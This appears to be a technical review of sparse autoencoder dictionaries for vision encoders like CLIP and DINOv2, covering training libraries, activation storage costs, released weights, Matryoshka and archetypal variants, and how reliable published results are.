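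Around March 2025, Prisma-Multimodal also uploaded TopK dictionaries for CelebA and Waterbirds, often several for the same layer. Three CelebA dictionaries for layer 10 all have a k of 128, but according to their file names they explain 88%, 91% and 92% of the variance. Differences of a few points between Prisma's other dictionaries may therefore come from the learning rate or the random seed. As of autumn 2025, the latest listed update was on 25 June 2025, to a dictionary for CLIP's MLP output at layer 10.

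The project also asks contributors to document the dataset, the order of the training data, the learning-rate schedule and the hardware, and to upload frequent checkpoints. Its own cards don't always meet this standard, as the leftover L1 coefficient shows. But they link to the training logs, which are the best place to resolve a conflict between a card and the paper. Before building on a dictionary, users should also remeasure its L0, explained variance and effect on accuracy, using held-out images. With a ViT-B/32 and the 50,000 ImageNet validation images, this takes minutes on a single graphics card.

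## Saev, Overcomplete and the use made of released dictionaries

An SAE works on vectors from any source, so the same training code can serve text and images. The open libraries differ mostly in how they get activations from the encoder to the SAE. Prisma can store or recompute them, while *saev* always stores them on disk. Overcomplete users have to supply the activations themselves, and the library mainly provides many kinds of dictionary.

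### Saev and the cost of storage

Stevens, Chao and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Scientifically Rigorous Interpretation of Vision Models*, used saev to train dictionaries on patch tokens from layer 11 of 12 in CLIP and DINOv2. Each dictionary has 24,576 latents and uses a ReLU with an L1 penalty. Each run covers 100 million patch vectors in batches of 16,384, or about 6,100 steps, and the learning rate and L1 coefficient rise from zero over the first 500 steps. They tried three learning rates and three L1 coefficients, then chose among the resulting dictionaries by inspecting their latents. The paper does not report L0 or explained variance for the dictionaries it releases.

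Saev stores each number in 32 bits, or four bytes. A vector of 768 numbers therefore takes 3,072 bytes, and 100 million such vectors take 307 GB.

| Activations | Vectors | Storage at 32 bits |
|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16, ImageNet, class token only | 1.28 million | 4 GB |
| ViT-B/16, patches for one saev run | 100 million | 307 GB |
| ViT-B/16, ImageNet, all 197 tokens | 252 million | 775 GB |
| DINOv2 ViT-B/14, ImageNet, 256 patches | 328 million | 1,008 GB |
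| SigLIP 2 ViT-L/16, 500,000 nature photographs, 256 patches, six layers | 768 million | 3,146 GB |

The last row is for an example command in the library's guide, OSU NLP Group's *Package saev*. The guide also lists 723 GB for one ImageNet pass with ViT-B/16, which is presumably the 775 GB figure in binary units, which are about 7% larger.

The run on 100 million vectors needs more disk space than the 307 GB those vectors occupy, because saev saves every patch of every image before sampling. Saving only 78 random patches per image would provide the same number of vectors without storing the rest. Pach and colleagues saved far fewer, keeping only two tokens per image.

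Using 16-bit numbers instead of 32-bit ones would also halve the storage. The coarser of the two common 16-bit formats rounds each number by at most 0.4%, so it adds a squared error below 0.002% of the vector's squared length. Most SAEs leave at least a few percent of the variance unexplained, so the rounding should rarely matter. Stevens and colleagues suggest trying lower precision, but the current file format, described in OSU NLP Group's *saev Sharded Activation File Protocol*, still allows only 32-bit numbers.

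The format splits the activations into files called shards, each with up to about 2.4 million vectors, and keeps all the tokens of an image in one shard. For ViT-B/16, a shard covers 12,182 images and takes 7.4 GB, so ImageNet fills 106 of them. Vectors within a shard are ordered by image, then layer, then token. A program can therefore calculate where any vector starts and read it directly, which helps when looking up the patches that activate a latent. Saev names each directory with a code computed from the encoder, layers and other settings, so if someone changes a setting, the new activations go into a new directory and can't mix with the old ones.

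According to the guide, reading from disk is often the slowest part of training, so Saev trains several SAEs on each batch it reads. Training SAEs with the nine combinations of settings that Stevens and colleagues tried would require reading 2.8 TB if they ran one after another, but 307 GB if they ran together. SAEs trained together must use the same batch size and data.

### Recomputing the activations

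EleutherAI's *Sparsify transformers with SAEs and transcoders* describes a library for language models that recomputes activations during training instead of storing them, so every new experiment has to run the model again.

The computation added by recomputing activations from an image encoder can be roughly estimated from the number of weights. A forward pass takes about two operations per weight for each token, and training takes about six. ViT-B/16 has 86 million weights, so producing one token's activations takes about 172 million operations. Training saev's SAE, which has 38 million weights, takes about 226 million per token. Recomputing therefore adds about three quarters to the computation for a single SAE, but only 8% if nine SAEs share each batch.

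Reading stored activations can be slower than recomputing them. A graphics card that performs 10¹⁴ operations per second would need about four minutes to train the SAE on 100 million vectors and another three to run the image encoder. Reading the 307 GB of stored vectors from a drive at 500 MB per second takes ten minutes. In practice, recomputing also requires loading and decoding about half a million images, which may take longer than running the encoder.

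Storing activations is worthwhile when they will be reused many times, for example over the 50 epochs that Fel and colleagues trained for, or in a series of experiments over several weeks. It also helps when the SAE uses few of the tokens that the encoder processes. For class tokens, the encoder must process 197 tokens to produce one training vector, which takes about 150 times as much computation as training the SAE on that vector. All of ImageNet's class tokens fit in 4 GB, so there is rarely a reason to recompute them.

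### Many methods in Overcomplete

Thomas Fel wrote *Overcomplete*, the Harvard Kempner Institute's PyTorch library for extracting concepts from vision models. It includes ReLU, TopK, BatchTopK and JumpReLU SAEs, and several forms of non-negative matrix factorisation (NMF). It also has tools for measuring dictionaries and visualising what their atoms represent.

Ordinary NMF works only on non-negative activations, but a vision transformer's residual stream contains both positive and negative values. Overcomplete therefore also offers Semi-NMF, which requires only the codes to be non-negative, and Convex-NMF, which builds each atom as a weighted average of data points. SAE codes are also non-negative, so Fel and colleagues could compare the methods at the same L0 on a ConvNeXt, a DINO, a SigLIP and a supervised vision transformer.

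To train an SAE, the user supplies activations, a dictionary size and a loss function, which makes it easy to test a new penalty or switch sparsity rules. The library never runs the encoder, so it works with any encoder, but the user has to extract, normalise and shuffle the activations.

The short example in the documentation can mislead a beginner because it doesn't shuffle the data. Skipping the shuffle is harmless with the random numbers used there, but not with real tokens saved in order.

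According to the Kempner Institute's *Archetypal Sparse Autoencoders (TopK & Jump)*, the TopK version of this variant, which keeps atoms close to the data, leaves 10% of the latents active unless the user sets k. In a dictionary of 10,000 latents, that means 1,000 active latents for a vector of 768 numbers, so a good reconstruction would mean little. The documentation's example sets k to 20.

The example also holds all its activations in memory, which would not work for the 252 million ViT-B/16 tokens in ImageNet. The Kempner Institute recommends Prisma for caching vision transformer activations. Saev's shards could also work, because a program can open them without loading them into memory. Either way, the user has to write a small loader to connect the two libraries.

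### Language-model libraries on image encoders

Of the main libraries built for language models, SAELens has done the most to accommodate images. Version 6 separated the SAE code from the code that runs a language model, partly so that people could train SAEs on vision models. It has no ready-made image pipeline, but its documentation includes a sketch for a ViT-B/16 and ImageNet. The user writes a function that runs the encoder and returns batches of activations, and the library handles the training.

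The sketch computes activations during training and stores them in a buffer. When the buffer is full, the library shuffles it, trains on half of the vectors and replaces them with new ones. The buffer holds 50,000 vectors, or about 254 images, so a batch of 4,096 contains an average of 16 tokens from each image. A buffer of 5 million vectors would cover about 25,000 images and take 15 GB of memory at 32 bits per value.

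The sketch's training settings also need changing. It trains on one million tokens, which is 244 steps, but the learning rate takes 1,000 steps to warm up, so the run would end with the learning rate at about a quarter of its intended value. The window for detecting dead latents is also 1,000 steps, so it would never elapse. The sketch trains on the class token as well as the patches, though its comments mention only patches. It also hard-codes the colour normalisation of the images, which someone using another encoder may have to change.

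Version 6 also dropped ghost gradients and always starts the decoder bias at zero, so it can't exactly reproduce the recipe that Lim and colleagues took from Fry, which uses ghost gradients and a nonzero starting bias. Repeating their run requires an older version or other code.

EleutherAI's library is less convenient for images because its trainer requires a Hugging Face language model and a dataset of tokenised text. Adapting it would mean replacing most of the data pipeline. The trainer supports TopK but not L1.

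Samuel Marks and others wrote a third library, dictionary_learning, for language models. SourcePulse's *dictionary_learning* lists standard, Gated, TopK, BatchTopK and JumpReLU SAEs, each with its own trainer. Pach and colleagues state in their repository, *sae for vlm*, that they used this implementation for their vision dictionaries. They had to supply the image activations themselves but did not have to write a new SAE.

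### Dictionaries available for download

Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and datasets, hosts the releases in the table. Stevens and colleagues' files are in the OSU NLP Group's *SAE-V* collection. The collection also includes a third dictionary, for BioCLIP, a version of CLIP for pictures of living things. That dictionary's name indicates a ViT-B/16 encoder, about 24,000 latents and iNat21, a large set of nature photographs.

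| Release | Encoder | Layers | Tokens | Training images | Latents | Sparsity rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saev | OpenAI CLIP ViT-B/16 | 11 of 12 | patches | ImageNet | 24,576 | ReLU with L1 |
| Saev | DINOv2 ViT-B/14 | 11 of 12 | patches | ImageNet | 24,576 | ReLU with L1 |
| CLIP-Scope | LAION CLIP ViT-L/14 | eight, from 2 to 22 | all 257 | 4.5 million from LAION-2B | 65,536 | TopK, k = 32 |
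| Prisma | DataComp CLIP ViT-B/32 | all 12 | all, patches or class token | ImageNet | 49,152 | ReLU with L1, or TopK |
| Prisma | DINO ViT-B/16 | all 12 | all | ImageNet | 49,152 | ReLU with L1 |
| Zaigrajew and colleagues | OpenAI CLIP ViT-L/14 | final image vector | one per image | 2.9 million from CC3M | 6,144 | Matryoshka, several values of k |

Zaigrajew and colleagues train their Matryoshka dictionary at several sparsity levels at once instead of at a single k. The row is for one of their released files.

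The released dictionaries have different licences. The page for saev's DINOv2 dictionary, OSU NLP Group's *SAE_DINOv2_24K_ViT-B-14_IN1K*, lists the permissive MIT licence. Ewington-Pitsos and Goyal released CLIP-Scope under CC BY 4.0, which allows reuse with credit. Hugging Face normally records a licence in a card's metadata, but the Prisma card *CLIP Sparse Autoencoder Checkpoint* has none, so anyone planning to redistribute that dictionary should ask first.

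The weights are small. Saev's DINOv2 file is 151 MB, the size of two 768 by 24,576 matrices of 32-bit numbers. The ImageNet activations used to train it take up more than 6,000 times as much space, so it is much easier to publish a dictionary than the data needed to retrain it.

Loading a dictionary takes one line of code with saev, but giving it the right activations is harder because layer numbering varies. Stevens and colleagues count layers from one, so their "layer 11" is the second-to-last. The loading example in saev's guide counts from zero and uses layer 10 for the same activations. Prisma also counts from zero, so its layer 11 is the last. Someone who matched Stevens and colleagues' layer 11 to Prisma's would compare dictionaries for different layers, and the code would run without an error.

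Scaling could also cause silent mistakes. The paper describes subtracting the mean activation and scaling every vector to unit length before training, but the guide advises against scaling because of a bug in the library, and its loading example passes raw activations to the SAE. If the released dictionaries were trained on unit-length vectors, raw activations would be far too long, and many latents would probably fire when they shouldn't. The configuration file published with the weights may record whether the activations were scaled. Testing both options on a few hundred images is also easy, since the wrong scaling should give a much worse reconstruction.

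### Which parts people reuse

Researchers have reused released code more than released weights. *saev* began as a copy of Fry's code, which was a copy of Joseph Bloom's code for language models. Stevens and colleagues changed the encoder from ViT-L/14 to ViT-B/16 and the training tokens from class tokens to patches, so they could not have used Fry's weights. Pach and colleagues could not have used the pre-trained dictionaries in dictionary_learning either, because those are for Pythia-70m, a small language model.

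The Kempner Institute lists three papers that used the Overcomplete library, all from 2025 and all with Fel as an author. One introduces archetypal SAEs. Another, *Universal Sparse Autoencoders*, looks for concepts that several vision models share, which requires training a single dictionary on all of them together. The third, *Projecting Assumptions*, examines how the choice of SAE limits the concepts it can find, so it needs new dictionaries for each type. Papers about training methods have to train their own dictionaries, even when many have already been released.

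The choice of training tokens can also rule out reusing a released dictionary. *Into the Rabbit Hull*, by Fel, Wang and colleagues, uses a 32,000-latent DINOv2 dictionary, and its main findings include latents that fire only on register tokens. Saev had already released a DINOv2 dictionary with three quarters as many latents, but it was trained only on patches, so it could not have revealed these register-only latents.

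Dictionary weights are reused, mostly by the people who trained them. Joseph and colleagues applied their ImageNet dictionaries to images of faces and birds. Lim and colleagues used PatchSAE to study CLIP after MaPLe had adapted it to new tasks. PatchSAE could be reused because MaPLe adds a few learned vectors to the input of some layers and leaves CLIP's own weights unchanged, so the directions in the residual stream should keep most of their meaning.

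Stevens and colleagues also applied their ImageNet dictionaries to other datasets without retraining them. A linear classifier they trained on CLIP's class token reached 79.9% accuracy on CUB's 200 bird species. They then took a photograph of a blue jay and reduced a latent that seemed to represent blue feathers. The prediction changed to Clark's nutcracker, a similar bird without the blue. They did the same with DINOv2 and a classifier that labels each patch of a scene. Suppressing a latent for sand changed the labels of the sandy patches to earth or water and left the other labels mostly unchanged.

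A dictionary can serve for such edits even if its reconstruction is poor. Stevens and colleagues add the reconstruction error back after changing the code from z to z′, so the edited activation is

$$x' = (x - \hat{x}) + \hat{x}' = x + W_{\text{dec}}(z' - z)$$

If the user changes nothing, the encoder gets its original activation back exactly. If the user sets one latent to zero, the activation loses only that latent's atom, weighted by the latent's strength. For this purpose, the quality of the individual atom therefore matters more than how much variance the whole dictionary explains.

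The bird results are encouraging for people who want to reuse an ImageNet dictionary for finer distinctions than ImageNet's labels require. Other latents represented a yellow chest and the black "necklace" of the Canada warbler. But Stevens and colleagues picked these examples by hand and did not report how often an edit had the intended effect. ImageNet also has dozens of bird classes, so CUB is not a hard test of whether a dictionary works on unfamiliar pictures.

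The BioCLIP dictionary illustrates how limited the reuse of dictionaries is. BioCLIP has the same ViT-B/16 design as OpenAI's CLIP, and saev already had a CLIP dictionary of the same size, but the OSU group trained a new one for BioCLIP because the two encoders may use different directions.

In all these cases, research teams used another team's code or settings, but not its trained weights. The sample is small, and someone who downloads a dictionary to browse its latents may never publish anything. Hugging Face's counters showed 15, 20 and 11 downloads for saev's three dictionaries in early 2025, soon after their release. Those counters can miss people who fetch the weights file directly, as saev's guide suggests doing.

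People probably prefer released code to released weights largely because training is quick. A new dictionary takes a few hours to train on one graphics card, which may be less work than finding out exactly how someone else numbered the layers and scaled the activations. Weights are more useful to people who want to study an encoder that already has a dictionary and do not mind which recipe produced it. They also let a second team check a published claim about a particular latent, since a newly trained dictionary may not contain that latent.

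Recipes also change quickly. In November 2025, nine months after releasing saev's dictionaries, Stevens, in *Training SAEs*, recommended quite different settings. TopK or BatchTopK replaces the L1 penalty, and a Matryoshka objective is added because it "learns much better features" in Stevens's experience. The learning rate falls to zero after the warm-up instead of staying constant. Each latent starts as a blend of a real activation and random weights:

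$$w = p\,(x - \mu) + (1 - p)\,r$$

Here μ is the mean activation, r is a random vector and p is the share taken from the data. Anthropic suggests p = 0.8 for SAEs, and Stevens notes that no single value seems to suit every case.

One of the new recommendations may be a step back for image encoders. Stevens now multiplies all activations by one constant, so that their average length is the square root of their dimension. This lets outlier patches dominate the loss, which the 2025 paper prevented by scaling each vector to unit length.

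## Matryoshka dictionaries for CLIP

Stevens's newer recipe adds a Matryoshka objective, named after nesting Russian dolls. The name covers two designs, both of which make the SAE reconstruct each vector several times, using more of the code each time, and add up the errors. Zaigrajew and colleagues vary how many latents may be active. *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues, 2025) instead varies how much of the dictionary the reconstruction may use. Pach and colleagues applied this second design to CLIP, so their results and those of Zaigrajew and colleagues concern different methods.

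### Nested sparsity and nested dictionaries

The loss with nested sparsity levels is

$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \alpha_i\,\lVert x - \hat{x}^{(k_i)}\rVert^2$$

Here x̂^(k) is the reconstruction from the k largest latents, k doubles from level to level, and αᵢ is the weight of level i. With a nested dictionary, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_{m \in M} \lVert x - \hat{x}^{(1:m)}\rVert^2$$

where x̂^(1:m) uses only the first m latents and M lists the sizes. The sparsity rule, usually BatchTopK, first picks the active latents from the whole dictionary. The loss then ignores any that lie beyond the first m.

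If eight latents have orthogonal, unit-length atoms and the code (0, 1, 2, 0, 0, 4, 0, 3) reconstructs a token exactly, leaving out a latent adds the square of its value to the error.

| Design | Level | Active latents used | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nested sparsity | k = 1 | 6 | 14 |
| Nested sparsity | k = 2 | 6, 8 | 5 |
| Nested sparsity | k = 4 | 2, 3, 6, 8 | 0 |
| Nested sparsity | k = 8 | 2, 3, 6, 8 | 0 |
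| Nested dictionary | first 2 | 2 | 29 |
| Nested dictionary | first 4 | 2, 3 | 25 |
| Nested dictionary | all 8 | 2, 3, 6, 8 | 0 |

With equal weights, the first loss is 19 and the second is 54. Swapping latents 1 and 6 changes the code to (4, 1, 2, 0, 0, 0, 0, 3). The first loss stays at 19 because it depends only on the sizes of the latents. The second falls to 13 + 9 + 0 = 22 because the largest latent is now in the first group.

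Only a nested dictionary has a fixed set of latents that comes first. With nested sparsity, latents are ranked by how strongly they activate on each image, so the same latent can be first on one image and fiftieth on another. The levels go from a rough description of each image to a precise one, but nothing in the loss sorts the latents from general to specific.

Gao and colleagues had already used two-level nested sparsity on language models. They added a second loss, computed with 4k active latents and given an eighth of the weight of the first, so that a TopK dictionary would also work when the number of active latents differed from k.

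### One dictionary for many values of k

Zaigrajew and colleagues trained their models on CLIP's final image vectors from CC3M and tested them on ImageNet. The models use eight levels of k, which double from 64 until the last is capped at 6,144, the number of latents in the dictionary. At that last level, selection keeps every latent, so the code is the ReLU output.

The top level should help prevent dead latents. Even a latent that never ranks among the 64 largest gets some gradient whenever its input is positive, and no L1 penalty pushes it down. It can still die if its input becomes negative on every image.

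The experiments used two sets of weights. Uniform weighting sets every αᵢ to 1. Reverse weighting gives the sparsest level the largest weight and the densest level a weight of 1, so with eight levels the weights run from 8 down to 1. Reverse weighting suits someone who will read only the strongest latents, while uniform weighting puts relatively more emphasis on the accuracy of the full code.

This design's main attraction is letting users choose k after training. Zaigrajew and colleagues test this with progressive recovery, which reconstructs each vector from its strongest latents and then adds more in steps. The nested loss trains the dictionary to reconstruct from many different numbers of latents, whereas a TopK dictionary is trained for only one and overfits to it.

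The abstract reports a cosine similarity of 0.99 and under 10% unexplained variance at 80% sparsity. This is less impressive than it sounds, because at that sparsity about 1,230 latents are active for a vector with only 768 dimensions. Any vector that the atoms can form with non-negative weights can be formed exactly from at most 768 of them, so an average of 1,230 is more than an exact code needs. It is also far too many for a person to read.

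The extra active latents add little, judging by a plain BatchTopK dictionary that Pach and colleagues trained on the final image vector of a closely related CLIP model. It has the same 768 input dimensions and 6,144 latents, and explains 78.2% of the variance with about 20 latents active. The dictionary from Zaigrajew and colleagues explains somewhere above 90%, but with some 60 times as many latents active. The comparison is rough because Pach and colleagues trained on ImageNet, while Zaigrajew and colleagues only tested on it.

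The baselines' sparsity figures also need careful reading. Zaigrajew and colleagues report a share of zeros of 0.950 for their TopK dictionary with k = 64, which means about 307 latents are active. With only 64 active, the share would be 0.990. The released code probably explains the difference. For a TopK model, it returns two sets of activations, one with only the k largest latents and one with every latent that is positive after the ReLU. The table seems to use the second set. Wittenmayer and colleagues applied the same measures to a dictionary of 8,192 latents with k = 64 and got 0.991, almost exactly what k implies, so the measure itself works as expected.

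If the reconstruction scores also come from the second code, the table puts TopK at a disadvantage. TopK would be running with nearly five times as many latents as it was trained for, whereas the Matryoshka dictionary was trained with all its positive latents at the top level. A fairer table would compare errors with every model limited to the same k, for example 32, 64 and 128.

Zaigrajew and colleagues also compared training on image vectors with training on text vectors. CLIP compares the two kinds directly, but they form separate clusters, so a bias b_pre learned from image vectors is the wrong origin for text vectors. For the text-trained dictionary with reverse weighting, they report identical figures for images and text. This is probably a copying error, so it is unclear how well that dictionary transfers to images.

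*Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders (MSAE) for CLIP* provides autoencoder weights for two CLIP models, ViT-L/14 and ViT-B/16. Keeping only the k strongest latents makes the code readable, but explained variance then needs to be measured again at that k.

### Why nest the dictionary

Nested dictionaries address the loss of general features, which gets worse as a dictionary grows. Training an SAE for sparsity favors replacing general latents with specific ones. *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* describes how general features then split into narrower ones or get absorbed by them.

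Suppose every animal adds a unit vector a to the activation, and every dog adds a second unit vector d at right angles to it. A sparse autoencoder can represent a dog image with two latents, one for animals and one for dogs, or with a single latent whose atom points along a + d. The single latent uses one fewer slot under TopK and reduces an L1 penalty from 2λ to 1.41λ. If the autoencoder uses it, the animal latent fires on cats and horses but not on dogs, so anyone using the animal latent to find animals will miss every dog.

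The nested loss penalizes absorption more heavily. Suppose the animal latent is in the first group and the dog latent is in the second. If the animal latent fires on a dog, the first group's squared error is 1, since only d is missing. If it does not fire, the error is 2. Absorption therefore adds 1 to the loss at each level before the dog latent becomes available. It can still lower the total loss if the slot it saves reduces the loss by more than that.

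The first tests used the two-billion-parameter version of Gemma 2. *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka SAEs*, the post that presented the design, reports worse reconstruction than BatchTopK but a similar loss when the language model runs on the reconstructions. The Matryoshka dictionary had five nested parts and an average of 32 active latents, and was trained on 500 million tokens. After training, a user can drop the later parts and run the smaller dictionary alone.

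### Pach and colleagues on CLIP

Pach and colleagues combined the nested dictionary with BatchTopK and k = 20. The four nested sizes are 1/16, 3/16, 7/16 and all of the latents, so each size adds about twice as many latents as the one before. The learning rate is 0.128 divided by the square root of the number of latents, which gives 0.001 for 16,384 latents and 0.0005 for 65,536.

The table compares the two kinds of dictionary on the class token at layer 22. The last two columns give their DINOv2 similarity score, averaged over latents.

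| Latents | In the first group | Explained variance, BatchTopK | Explained variance, Matryoshka | Similarity, BatchTopK | Similarity, Matryoshka |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,024 | 64 | 68.7% | 65.5% | 0.14 | 0.17 |
| 4,096 | 256 | 74.9% | 71.5% | 0.20 | 0.23 |
| 16,384 | 1,024 | 76.8% | 75.4% | 0.21 | 0.23 |
| 65,536 | 4,096 | 77.4% | 76.6% | 0.17 | 0.18 |

Nesting lowers explained variance by about three points in small dictionaries and by less than one in the largest, probably because the first group grows with the dictionary. With 65,536 latents, the first group is as large as the whole dictionary in the second row, so having to reconstruct on its own is a mild constraint. At layer 11, the wider Matryoshka dictionaries even reconstruct slightly better than the plain ones.

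The gain in similarity is small and doesn't hold everywhere. At layer 23, the largest Matryoshka dictionary scores 0.12 and the plain one 0.17. With a small CLIP model instead of DINOv2 as the similarity measure, both kinds of dictionary score 0.62 at layer 22 with 16,384 latents. For SigLIP, the two kinds have nearly the same averages at every layer tested.

Changing k has a much larger effect than nesting. On the final image vector, lowering k from 50 to 1 raised the average similarity from 0.07 to 0.37 but reduced explained variance from 74.9% to 31.3%. The appendix gives the expansion factor for these runs as 16, but it was probably 1, because the results for k = 20 exactly match those of the 768-latent dictionary, which explains 66.8% of the variance. The dictionary with expansion factor 16 explains 77.6%. The trade-off may therefore differ in a wide dictionary.

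### The species test

Pach and colleagues also tested whether the groups match a hierarchy that people already use. They trained a dictionary of 1,536 latents on iNaturalist, a large collection of labelled photographs of living things, with nested sizes of 3, 16, 69, 359 and 1,536. They based these sizes on the numbers of kingdoms, phyla, classes, orders and families in the dataset's species tree.

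For each latent, they took the 16 images that activated it most and found the lowest branch of the tree shared by each pair. A depth of 1 means the two species share only a kingdom, 2 means they also share a phylum, and so on. If each group matched its rank, the average depths would be about 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5.

| Group | Latents added | Intended rank | Average depth | Average similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
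| 1 | 3 | kingdom | 3.33 | 0.06 |
| 2 | 13 | phylum | 2.92 | 0.08 |
| 3 | 53 | class | 3.85 | 0.09 |
| 4 | 290 | order | 3.86 | 0.16 |
| 5 | 1,177 | family | 4.06 | 0.24 |

Pach and colleagues conclude that depth correlates with Matryoshka level, but the correlation is loose. Average depth falls from the first level to the second and hardly changes from the third to the fourth. It rises by less than one rank from the first level to the last, whereas a match between depth and level would require a rise of four. The average for the first level is also based on only three latents.

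Using only each latent's 16 strongest images may hide some of the structure. If beetles activate a general animal latent most strongly, those images could all be close-ups of beetles, and the test would count the latent as specific. Sampling images from the latent's whole range of activations would make this mistake less likely.

The test also lacks a baseline. One could train an ordinary BatchTopK dictionary on the same images, sort its latents by how often they fire, and cut the list at 3, 16, 69 and 359. If the depths rose just as much, nesting would not explain the increase. One version of the paper's abstract included the claim that the hierarchies align well with expert-defined structures such as the iNaturalist taxonomy. The abstract in the conference proceedings omits this claim, which fits the evidence better.

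### CFM, a Matryoshka dictionary for patches

Wittenmayer and colleagues applied the nested dictionary to patches in a system called CFM. It takes patch vectors from the last attention layer of a CLIP ViT-B/16, which can be compared directly with CLIP's text vectors. CFM smooths the patch vectors, using DINO to find similar patches. The dictionary has 8,192 latents in six groups of roughly 66, 246, 492, 983, 1,966 and 4,448, and uses BatchTopK with k = 12.

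Training took three passes over about two billion patches from CC12M, at a learning rate of 10⁻⁴. Each batch held all 16,268 patches from 83 images instead of patches shuffled across the dataset, though this may not matter much over some 330,000 steps. At the end, fewer than 10 latents were dead and explained variance was about 73%.

With the same width and k, the version trained on ImageNet explained 85.2%. This is closer to a controlled comparison of image sources than the early CLIP dictionaries were, although each dictionary appears to have been tested on the same kind of images it was trained on. The 73% may also be slightly too high. Wittenmayer and colleagues held out 10% of the patches, and if they did not hold out whole images, many test patches had near-copies in the training set.

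Without smoothing, the average score for labelling each region of an image from text fell from 41.4 to 28.3, while ImageNet accuracy fell only from 78.8% to 77.7%. Most of the drop in the labelling score probably comes from CLIP's own vectors, since a method that labels regions directly from unsmoothed CLIP vectors, with no dictionary, scores 27.1.

The sparsity rule and nesting matter less, except that L1 does poorly. In the next table, part consistency measures how well a latent's patches overlap with the same labelled object part across images. The last column uses DINOv2 to measure the similarity between regions where a latent fires. All four dictionaries were trained on ImageNet.

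| Dictionary | ImageNet accuracy | Region labelling | Part consistency | Region similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matryoshka with BatchTopK | 78.8% | 41.4 | 15.4 | 0.561 |
| BatchTopK | 78.9% | 41.1 | 14.6 | 0.567 |
| TopK | 78.7% | 41.3 | 14.3 | 0.543 |
| ReLU with L1 | 77.4% | 41.3 | 2.8 | 0.315 |

Matryoshka and plain BatchTopK perform almost equally well. Wittenmayer and colleagues prefer Matryoshka because they think the plain versions cannot extract hierarchies, but they did not test this in their ablation.

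### A hierarchy or an order of frequency?

The loss does not tell the SAE which latents belong under which. Wittenmayer and colleagues work that out after training, from which latents fire on the same patches. For a possible parent i and child j, they compute

$$C_{ij} = \frac{\sum_{p:\, i \text{ and } j \text{ active}} A_{jp}}{\sum_{p:\, j \text{ active}} A_{jp}}$$

where A_jp is the child's activation on patch p. If a turtle-shell latent fires on four patches with strengths 5, 3, 1 and 1, and a turtle latent is active on the first two, then C = 8/10. They accept a link when C is at least 0.75, a threshold they chose by looking at the resulting hierarchies. A latent can have several parents.

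Frequency alone could produce much of the order between groups. A latent in CFM's first group contributes to all six reconstructions, while a latent in the last group contributes to only the final one. Training therefore lowers the loss most by placing the features with the largest p·a² first, and these are mostly common features. This would happen even if no feature were a special case of another. For example, sky and printed text could both end up in the first group and a rare kind of stain in the last, though the three are unrelated. Wittenmayer and colleagues note that firing frequency correlates with the groups.

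Most of the links must reflect a real dependence between latents. If two latents fired independently, C would be about equal to the parent's overall firing rate, so it would reach 0.75 by chance only if the parent fired on at least three quarters of all patches. With 12 latents active per patch, at most 12/0.75 = 16 latents can fire that often.

Their direction is less certain. A parent must be active on most of the patches where its child fires, so it can hardly be much rarer than the child. The more common latent of a pair will therefore usually be labelled the parent, whether the child is a special case of it, a part of it or something that tends to appear with it.

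Wittenmayer and colleagues checked the direction of the links by showing GPT-5.5 the five images that most strongly activated each latent in 1,000 linked pairs. In 727 pairs, both latents seemed to represent a coherent concept. GPT-5.5 identified a clear parent and child in 376 of these, and its choice matched CFM's in 300. That is 80% of the pairs with a clear direction, where guessing would give 50%, but only 30% of all the pairs sampled. Five images may be too few to recognise a general concept, as in the species test. People rated most of 990 linked pairs as mostly or fully related, but they did not judge direction.

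Naming provides another hint of hierarchy. CFM names a latent by finding the text vector closest to its atom, which works for the first group but often fails for later ones. The atom for baked potatoes was closest to "Inspiron", a laptop brand, but CFM found a suitable name after adding the atom of its parent, potatoes. Later atoms seem to act as corrections to earlier ones, so they are best interpreted together with the latents that fire alongside them.

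This evidence makes it plausible that CFM contains real hierarchies, but it doesn't show that nesting produced them. The search for parents uses only the activations, not the groups, so it would work equally well on the plain BatchTopK dictionary from the ablation. If nesting prevents absorption, the search should find more links in CFM than in the plain dictionary, because an absorbed parent doesn't activate when its child does. The comparison would need several training runs of each kind of dictionary, since Matryoshka dictionaries agree poorly across random seeds.

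## Archetypal dictionaries and the dispute over their stability

Ideally, training the same dictionary twice would produce the same atoms. A latent that appears in one run but not the next, such as one for dog shadows, may reflect the random seed more than the encoder. When Fel and colleagues trained TopK dictionaries on DINOv2 four times, changing only the seed, matched atoms had an average cosine similarity of only about 0.54. Their remedy, the archetypal SAE, builds each atom from real activations and raised the average to 0.93. About a year later, Brzozowski and Chung (2026) argued in *Ablating Archetypes* that the gain came from giving every archetypal run the same starting point.

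### Matching two dictionaries

The latents of an SAE have no fixed order, so atom 12 in one run may correspond to atom 1,740 in another. Fel and colleagues pair the atoms with the Hungarian algorithm, which finds the one-to-one pairing with the highest total cosine similarity. For two dictionaries D and D′ with k unit-length atoms as rows, the score is

$$\text{stability}(D, D') = \max_{\Pi}\ \frac{1}{k}\,\text{Tr}\big(D^{\top}\Pi D'\big)$$

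where Π reorders the atoms of D′. Suppose each dictionary has two atoms, with these cosine similarities:

| | Run B, atom 1 | Run B, atom 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Run A, atom 1 | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| Run A, atom 2 | 0.8 | 0.1 |

Pairing the two most similar atoms first gives one pair at 0.9 and leaves another at 0.1, for an average of 0.5. The Hungarian algorithm selects the two pairs at 0.8 instead. A simpler measure matches every atom in run A to its nearest neighbour in run B, even if another atom already has the same match. This gives 0.85 here and never gives less than the Hungarian score.

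The definition also lets an atom be matched with another atom's opposite. Latents can't be negative, so opposite atoms represent different concepts. In DINOv2, *Into the Rabbit Hull* finds a nearly opposite pair of atoms for white shirts and black shirts. If the code follows the definition, the score could count those two as the same concept.

An average similarity of 0.54 could mean that half the atoms have exact counterparts in another run and the rest match no better than chance (about 0.12 for 2,000 random directions in 768 dimensions), or that every atom has a mediocre match at 0.54. In a blog post, Fel, Lubana and colleagues (2025, *Archetypal SAEs*) describe scores near 0.4 or 0.5 as replacing almost half of the concepts, which would be right in the first case. But in one of their examples, the second most important latent for rabbits in one run had only a mediocre best match in another,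 with a similarity of 0.58.

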